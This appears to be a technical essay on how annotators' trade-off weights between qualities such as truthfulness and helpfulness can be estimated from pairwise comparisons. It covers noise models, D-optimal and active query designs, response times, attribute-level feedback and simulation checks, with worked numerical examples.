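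How much the estimated weights are distorted depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose this happens in 20% of comparisons where response A is one point more truthful and two points less helpful. If people toss a coin, A still wins half the time, and the analyst still estimates the trade-off ratio correctly as 2. If they pick the longer response, and A is longer, then A wins 60% of the time. The analyst would wrongly conclude that a point of truthfulness is worth more than two points of helpfulness. Richer noise models could allow for such a habit, but only if the analyst knew which habit to include.

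### Rules that people endorse

Not every departure from a weighted sum is a flaw. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model of moral judgment should keep a person's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. The interviewee who counted one dependent the same as two gave a moral reason. They thought a child losing a parent was a terrible harm, and they were unwilling to weigh one child's suffering against two children's. A constant weight per dependent would misrepresent this person's view.

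Another interviewee described themselves as "in a spot of indecisiveness" and then decided based on years of life gained. This looks more like a way to finish a hard question than a principle, but someone who believed that years of life should always come first would have made the same choice. Choices alone can't distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. The obvious additional evidence here is whether people still accept the rule after seeing what it implies in other cases.

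Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life after the transplant. An analyst who set the weight on working hours to zero because of the first statement would have contradicted the person's later judgment, and one who relied only on the later choice would have missed the person's doubts about using working hours at all.

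## Comparisons designed to reveal weights

Some people can say which of two attributes matters more to them, but not by how much. A researcher may still be able to measure this by varying how much of one attribute they must give up to gain the other, until their choice flips. Suppose an annotator dislikes both factual errors and padding. Responses A and B are the same, except that A corrects one of B's errors and adds k words of padding. The annotator picks A when k is small and B when k is large. The value of k at which the choice flips is the annotator's trade-off ratio, in words per error.

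If the ratio is somewhere between 0 and 320 words and the annotator never makes mistakes, each answer can halve the range. For someone whose ratio is 135, the search goes like this:

| Extra words in A | Choice | Remaining range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | B | 0 to 160 |
| 80 | A | 80 to 160 |
| 120 | A | 120 to 160 |
| 140 | B | 120 to 140 |
| 130 | A | 130 to 140 |

Each question halves the range, so five questions narrow it from 320 words to 10. A survey with fixed questions would need 31 (at 10, 20 and so on up to 310 words) to do the same for every annotator. With 29 qualities there are 28 ratios to find, which would take 140 questions at five per ratio.

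One wrong answer can make the search miss the flipping point. If this annotator wrongly picks A on the first question, the range becomes 160 to 320, and four correct answers then narrow it to 160 to 170. Mistakes are also most likely near the flipping point, where most of the search's questions fall. With real annotators, the analyst has to ask many questions around that point and fit a model to the answers.

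### Efficient designs

The information matrix shows how precisely a set of pairs can estimate the weights. In the Bradley-Terry model it is

I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ,

where x is the list of differences within a pair, p is A's win rate, and the sum runs over all judgments. The inverse of I approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. A judgment adds more information when the win rate is close to 50%, because p(1 − p) is then at its largest, and when the differences are large. If the pairs fail the rank condition, the determinant of I is zero.

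A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that makes this determinant as large as possible, which makes the confidence region for the weights as small as possible. These are five designs for an annotator with weights of (2, 1) on truthfulness and helpfulness, each with 100 judgments of two kinds of pair:

| Kinds of pair | A's win rates | Determinant, relative to the first row | Standard error of the trade-off ratio |
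|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 88%, 73% | 1 | 0.55 |
| (1, −1) and (1, −2) | 73%, 50% | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| (1, −1) and (1, −3) | 73%, 27% | 7.5 | 0.16 |
| (2, −3) and (1, −3) | 73%, 27% | 17 | 0.11 |
| (3, −4) and (1, −4) | 88%, 12% | 34 | 0.11 |

The dominance pairs in the first row would need about 26 times as many judgments to estimate the ratio as precisely as the conflict pairs in the fourth. The last design has twice the determinant of the fourth but estimates the ratio no more precisely, because the determinant also increases with precision about the noise scale. An auditor who needs only the ratio should minimise its standard error directly.

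The win rates depend on the weights, so an analyst needs a rough idea of the weights to design the questions that will estimate them. Huber and Zwerina (1996) explain in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* that researchers traditionally avoided guessing the weights by assuming they were all zero. They show that reasonable advance guesses give more efficient designs, because the options in each question can then be closer in value, which they call utility balance.

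A bad guess can make the estimate much less precise. If the annotator's true weights are (1, 2), the pairs in the fourth row have win rates of 2% and 1%, and the standard error of the ratio is about 0.5, as large as the ratio itself. The dominance pairs would give a standard error of only 0.14. An analyst can reduce this risk by starting with a varied set of pairs and using the first answers to choose the next ones.

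Researchers now use these methods to choose comparisons for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, also covers how to choose annotators and warns that optimal designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests D-optimal selection with a language model in which only a linear layer on top is trained to score responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends similar methods for linear Bradley-Terry models fitted to embeddings.

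The weights in these models apply to the coordinates of an embedding, none of which is truthfulness or helpfulness. D-optimality can't help find the right objectives either, because mixing the objectives with any invertible matrix A multiplies the determinant of every design's information matrix by the same factor, (det A)². The same pairs are therefore optimal for all equivalent descriptions of an annotator.

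Designing pairs of texts is also harder than setting times and prices on a card. A developer can prompt a model for responses that differ in their values, or edit existing responses, but an edit that adds words often adds content too. The developer can instead select from existing responses. For this case, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) finds the best mix of comparisons, rounds it to a fixed number of distinct pairs from the pool, and bases its guarantee on the pairs selected. A better selection rule can't make up for a pool that has no suitable conflict pairs.

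### Active queries in robotics

Robotics researchers developed many of the methods for choosing each question based on earlier answers. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how people want an autonomous car to drive. Demonstrations can be difficult to give, and people struggle to rate a drive numerically, so the researchers had people compare two short drives.

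Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) describe the algorithm in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. A drive's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, heading, distance from the lane and distance from other cars. The computer then repeats four steps:

1. Draw many candidate weight vectors from the current distribution over weights.
2. Find two drives for which either answer would rule out as much of that distribution as possible.
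3. Ask the person which drive they prefer.
4. Give more probability to the weights that predicted the answer.

This resembles how Pan and colleagues cut down the triangle of possible weights for MultiPref raters, but here the algorithm chooses where to cut, and an answer that conflicts with some weights makes them less probable without excluding them. Sadigh and colleagues found that the algorithm approached the true reward faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

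In Bıyık and Sadigh's five simulated tasks, finding each question took between 79 and 189 seconds. They reduced this to between four and six seconds by choosing questions in groups of ten and dropping those that were too similar. The simulated person made no mistakes. They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The cosine can be high even when the estimated trade-off ratio is far from the true one. With true weights of (2, 1), and so a true ratio of 2, an estimate with a cosine of 0.95 could have a ratio of 1.0 or 6.8.

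Ten people then answered 150 questions each. Their estimated driving weights were similar, except that two people were more tolerant of collisions. About 70 questions were enough to produce sensible driving in the test scenario. The study shows that the method can produce plausible driving, but not how accurately it recovered the weights, because these people's true weights are unknown.

The original selection rule also has a flaw, identified in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019). If the two drives are identical, each answer has a 50% probability under every set of weights, and the rule gives this useless question the highest possible score. The rule had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at some other question. It could still select questions such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

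Their replacement chooses the question with the largest expected information gain, which is

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty if the weights were known).

Suppose an annotator's weights on two objectives are equally likely to be (3, 3) or (9, 3). If response A scores 1 point higher than response B on the first objective and 2 points lower on the second, A wins 5% of the time under the first set of weights and 95% under the second. If the differences are 0.1 and 0.2 points instead, A wins 43% of the time under the first set and 57% under the second. A's overall win rate is 50% in both comparisons, so a rule that uses only that rate scores them equally. The expected information gain about the weights is about 0.72 bits for the first comparison and 0.02 bits for the second.

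In simulations with 100 random sets of weights, the new rule learned faster in all four tasks. In a study with 15 people using simulators and 12 using a real robot, participants found its questions easier. They also preferred the behaviour it had learned in the two tasks where the researchers compared final results. The researchers had asked everyone to rank the features beforehand, which was meant to make their choices more consistent and may have done so.

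Later work has often aimed at good behaviour instead of accurate weights. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) lets a developer decide which differences between reward functions matter, then chooses questions to resolve only those. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) chooses questions that give precise estimates of the differences in value between similar options. An auditor could use the same idea to choose questions that estimate the trade-off ratio. Questions chosen only to separate weights that produce different behaviour would reveal little about that ratio.

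### When balanced questions change how people choose

Efficient designs favour questions in which each option has advantages and neither is clearly better. Such questions may make people answer less consistently or use a rule of thumb. Participants in the kidney studies were less consistent on hard pairs, and people in the travel experiment that Hensher reviewed reported ignoring more attributes when the options were similar.

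Extra noise alone is a modest problem. Suppose the annotator is half as consistent on the conflict pairs (2, −3) and (1, −3), so that choices there follow weights of (1, 0.5) instead of (2, 1). The standard error of the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.19, still much smaller than the 0.55 for dominance pairs. If the noise affects both responses equally, the flipping point also does not move.

A change in how people decide is more serious. Suppose an annotator weights truthfulness at 2 and helpfulness at 1 in four hard comparisons out of five, and simply picks the more truthful response in the fifth. When response A is 1 point more truthful and 2 points less helpful, it now wins 60% of the time instead of half. With the same lead in truthfulness, it has to be about 2.5 points less helpful to win half the time. We would therefore estimate a ratio of 2.5 instead of 2, however many answers we collected.

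Easy questions don't remove the problem, because a dominance pair requires no trade-off. Large differences can help annotators notice what they are giving up, and questions with win rates of around 73% and 27% avoid the closest calls with little loss of precision. An analyst can also estimate the ratio of the weights separately from easier and harder conflict pairs. The two estimates should agree if annotators only become noisier, but differ if they start to rely on one attribute. Allowing "undecided" as an answer can also make annotators less tempted to use a rule of thumb.

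Choosing questions by information gain avoids some hard questions, but it treats a question as hard when the options are close in value. It therefore doesn't distinguish a choice that leaves someone torn from one where little is at stake. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

Adapting the questions to earlier answers can also bias the estimated weights. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* examines this in market research, where people rate how much better one product is than another. For products with two yes/no features, it proves that adaptive utility balance overestimates the weights on average, with smaller weights overestimated by a larger proportion. The estimated ratio of a large weight to a small one therefore tends to be too low.

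A simplified example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a true weight is 1, and a single answer gives an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The analyst asks again only after a low estimate, because the options then seem close in value, and averages the two estimates. The low estimates rise to 0.75 on average but the high ones stay at 1.5, so the overall average is 1.125. Choosing all the pairs before seeing any answers avoids this bias, but the analyst then can't correct a bad initial guess.

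### Response times and preference strength

A choice shows which response an annotator prefers, and a faster choice may indicate a stronger preference. Suppose an annotator picks A at (1, −1) and again at (0, 1), where A is one point more helpful and otherwise equal. The first choice shows that w₁ exceeds w₂. If the second preference is stronger, then w₂ exceeds w₁ − w₂, so w₁/w₂ is below 2. The two choices alone couldn't provide this upper limit, so knowing which preference is stronger makes the second pair, a dominance pair, useful.

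ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses this kind of evidence to train reward models. It first sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator, because some people read faster than others. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from the fastest to the slowest decision, then fits values that make this ranking probable. For two comparisons, let g₁ be the difference in value between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster decision, and g₂ the difference in the slower one. The probability of the ranking is

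[exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1)] × [exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with no difference in value, placed last in every ranking. This pushes g₁ and g₂ to be positive, so that the chosen responses have the higher values. If a group has only one comparison, only the second factor remains, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The method requires only that faster decisions tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group, and assumes nothing about how many seconds correspond to a given difference in value. In simulations where the groups differed in speed, it matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on all the data while using 61% to 83% as much data.

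Response times failed on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times included work on attribute scores and written justifications. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Even random rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test set, though not on RewardBench 2, so some of the improvement on MultiPref came from the training method rather than from information about preference strength.

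Reliable signals of how strongly each person prefers a response would remove much of the uncertainty that remains when they judge a pair only once. A complete ranking of the differences in value can, under reasonable assumptions, determine the values up to a scale and a constant. But response time depends on how long an attribute takes to check as well as on the strength of the preference. If factual errors take longer to find than poor organisation, choices based on truthfulness will look weaker than they are, and grouping by annotator won't correct this. Agreement is also hard for an auditor to interpret, because it combines the strength of four people's preferences with the differences between them.

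### Questions about single attributes

Annotators can also say which response is better on each attribute and which attributes decided their choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, using a game about choosing mushrooms and a task about booking flights. Their method trains a model on both the overall choice and the attribute-level choices. It assumes that any attribute a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that comparison, so it adds training examples in which the two options' values for that attribute are swapped and the winner stays the same.

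With simulated answers about mushrooms, the full method needed fewer comparisons than overall choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better with real people's descriptions of flights. In a further study with 36 people, those who described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration, but with only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. The researchers had also told participants which features to value and trained them to calculate the scores, so the study tested whether people can communicate weights they had been given rather than their own.

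Attribute-level answers tie each learned objective to something a person has judged. They show whether more of an attribute is better or worse, but not how large its weight is, because an annotator can be certain that one response is better organised and still care very little about organisation.

The assumption about unmentioned attributes can also produce false trade-offs. Suppose an annotator has weights of (4, 3, 2) and picks A because it is one point better on all three attributes, but mentions only the first. The method would create a new pair with differences of (1, −1, −1) and record A as the winner, but this annotator would prefer B, whose weighted total is higher by 1. The annotator would then appear to decide on the first attribute alone, although the original pair contained no evidence of that. Peng and colleagues also note that when the method is applied to language models, swapping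 an attribute such as toxicity between two texts may be hard.

### What annotators read

An annotator can't weigh a factual error they didn't read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what people read by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, and three people judged each pair.

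Annotators often skipped the later parts of responses, and skipped more of the response they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16). In 54% of trials they returned to a section they had already left, most often the response they went on to choose. Annotators who disagreed with each other read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315). That fits the idea that close decisions take longer, but a 7% difference in the averages is too small to rank individual preferences reliably.

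Records of what annotators read can, in some cases, distinguish indifference from not having seen the relevant text. If the only factual error is in a final sentence that no annotator uncovered, an analyst can exclude that pair when estimating the weight on truthfulness. If an annotator did uncover the sentence, we still don't know whether they recognised the error.

The direction of causation is also unclear. People may reject a response because they read less of it, or stop reading because they have already decided to reject it. Someone who gives very large weight to the opening paragraph's relevance could reasonably ignore everything after it. De Langis and colleagues' interface may also have changed people's habits, since several participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

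### Testing the pairs on simulated annotators

Before paying for labels, a developer can run a parameter-recovery simulation to check whether the chosen pairs could reveal the weights even under ideal conditions. The developer invents annotators with known weights, simulates their choices on the actual pairs, fits the planned model and compares the estimates with the true weights. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimates would vary with the planned number of labels. The developer should also simulate annotators who don't use weights, and check whether they can be detected from the fit.

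Here are the long-run results for three simulated annotators who each judge equal numbers of the same kinds of pair:

| Simulated annotator | A's win rate at (1, −1) | At (1, −2) | At (0, 1) | Weights fitted to the first two kinds | Weights fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses weights of (2, 1) | 73% | 50% | 73% | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Uses weights of (2, 0) | 88% | 88% | 50% | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
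| Picks the more truthful response, or the more helpful one if they tie, with 12% errors | 88% | 88% | 88% | (2, 0) | (4.4, 1.5) |

With only the first two kinds of pair, the third annotator is indistinguishable from someone who doesn't care about helpfulness. Adding (0, 1) pairs separates the two, but the fitted weights then imply a trade-off ratio of 3 for the third annotator, who never trades truthfulness for helpfulness. The only sign of this problem is that the model fits badly, predicting win rates of 95%, 81% and 81% instead of 88% for all three.

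The developer is more likely to notice the bad fit with more labels. By a standard approximation, a test at the 5% level would detect it about 96% of the time with 100 judgments of each kind, but only about 22% of the time with ten. Many annotators in real datasets judge fewer than ten conflict pairs, so a simulation would often show in advance that their individual weights can't be recovered.

The check also depends on which alternatives the developer thinks to simulate. An annotator with weights of (60, 12) who clicks at random 24% of the time would produce win rates of 88% on all three kinds of pair, the same as the rule-follower. Adding (1, −4) wouldn't distinguish them, because this annotator's trade-off ratio is 5, so both would usually pick A. If the truthfulness scale allowed half points, the developer could add (0.5, −4), where the annotator with weights would usually pick B and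 the rule-follower would usually pick A.
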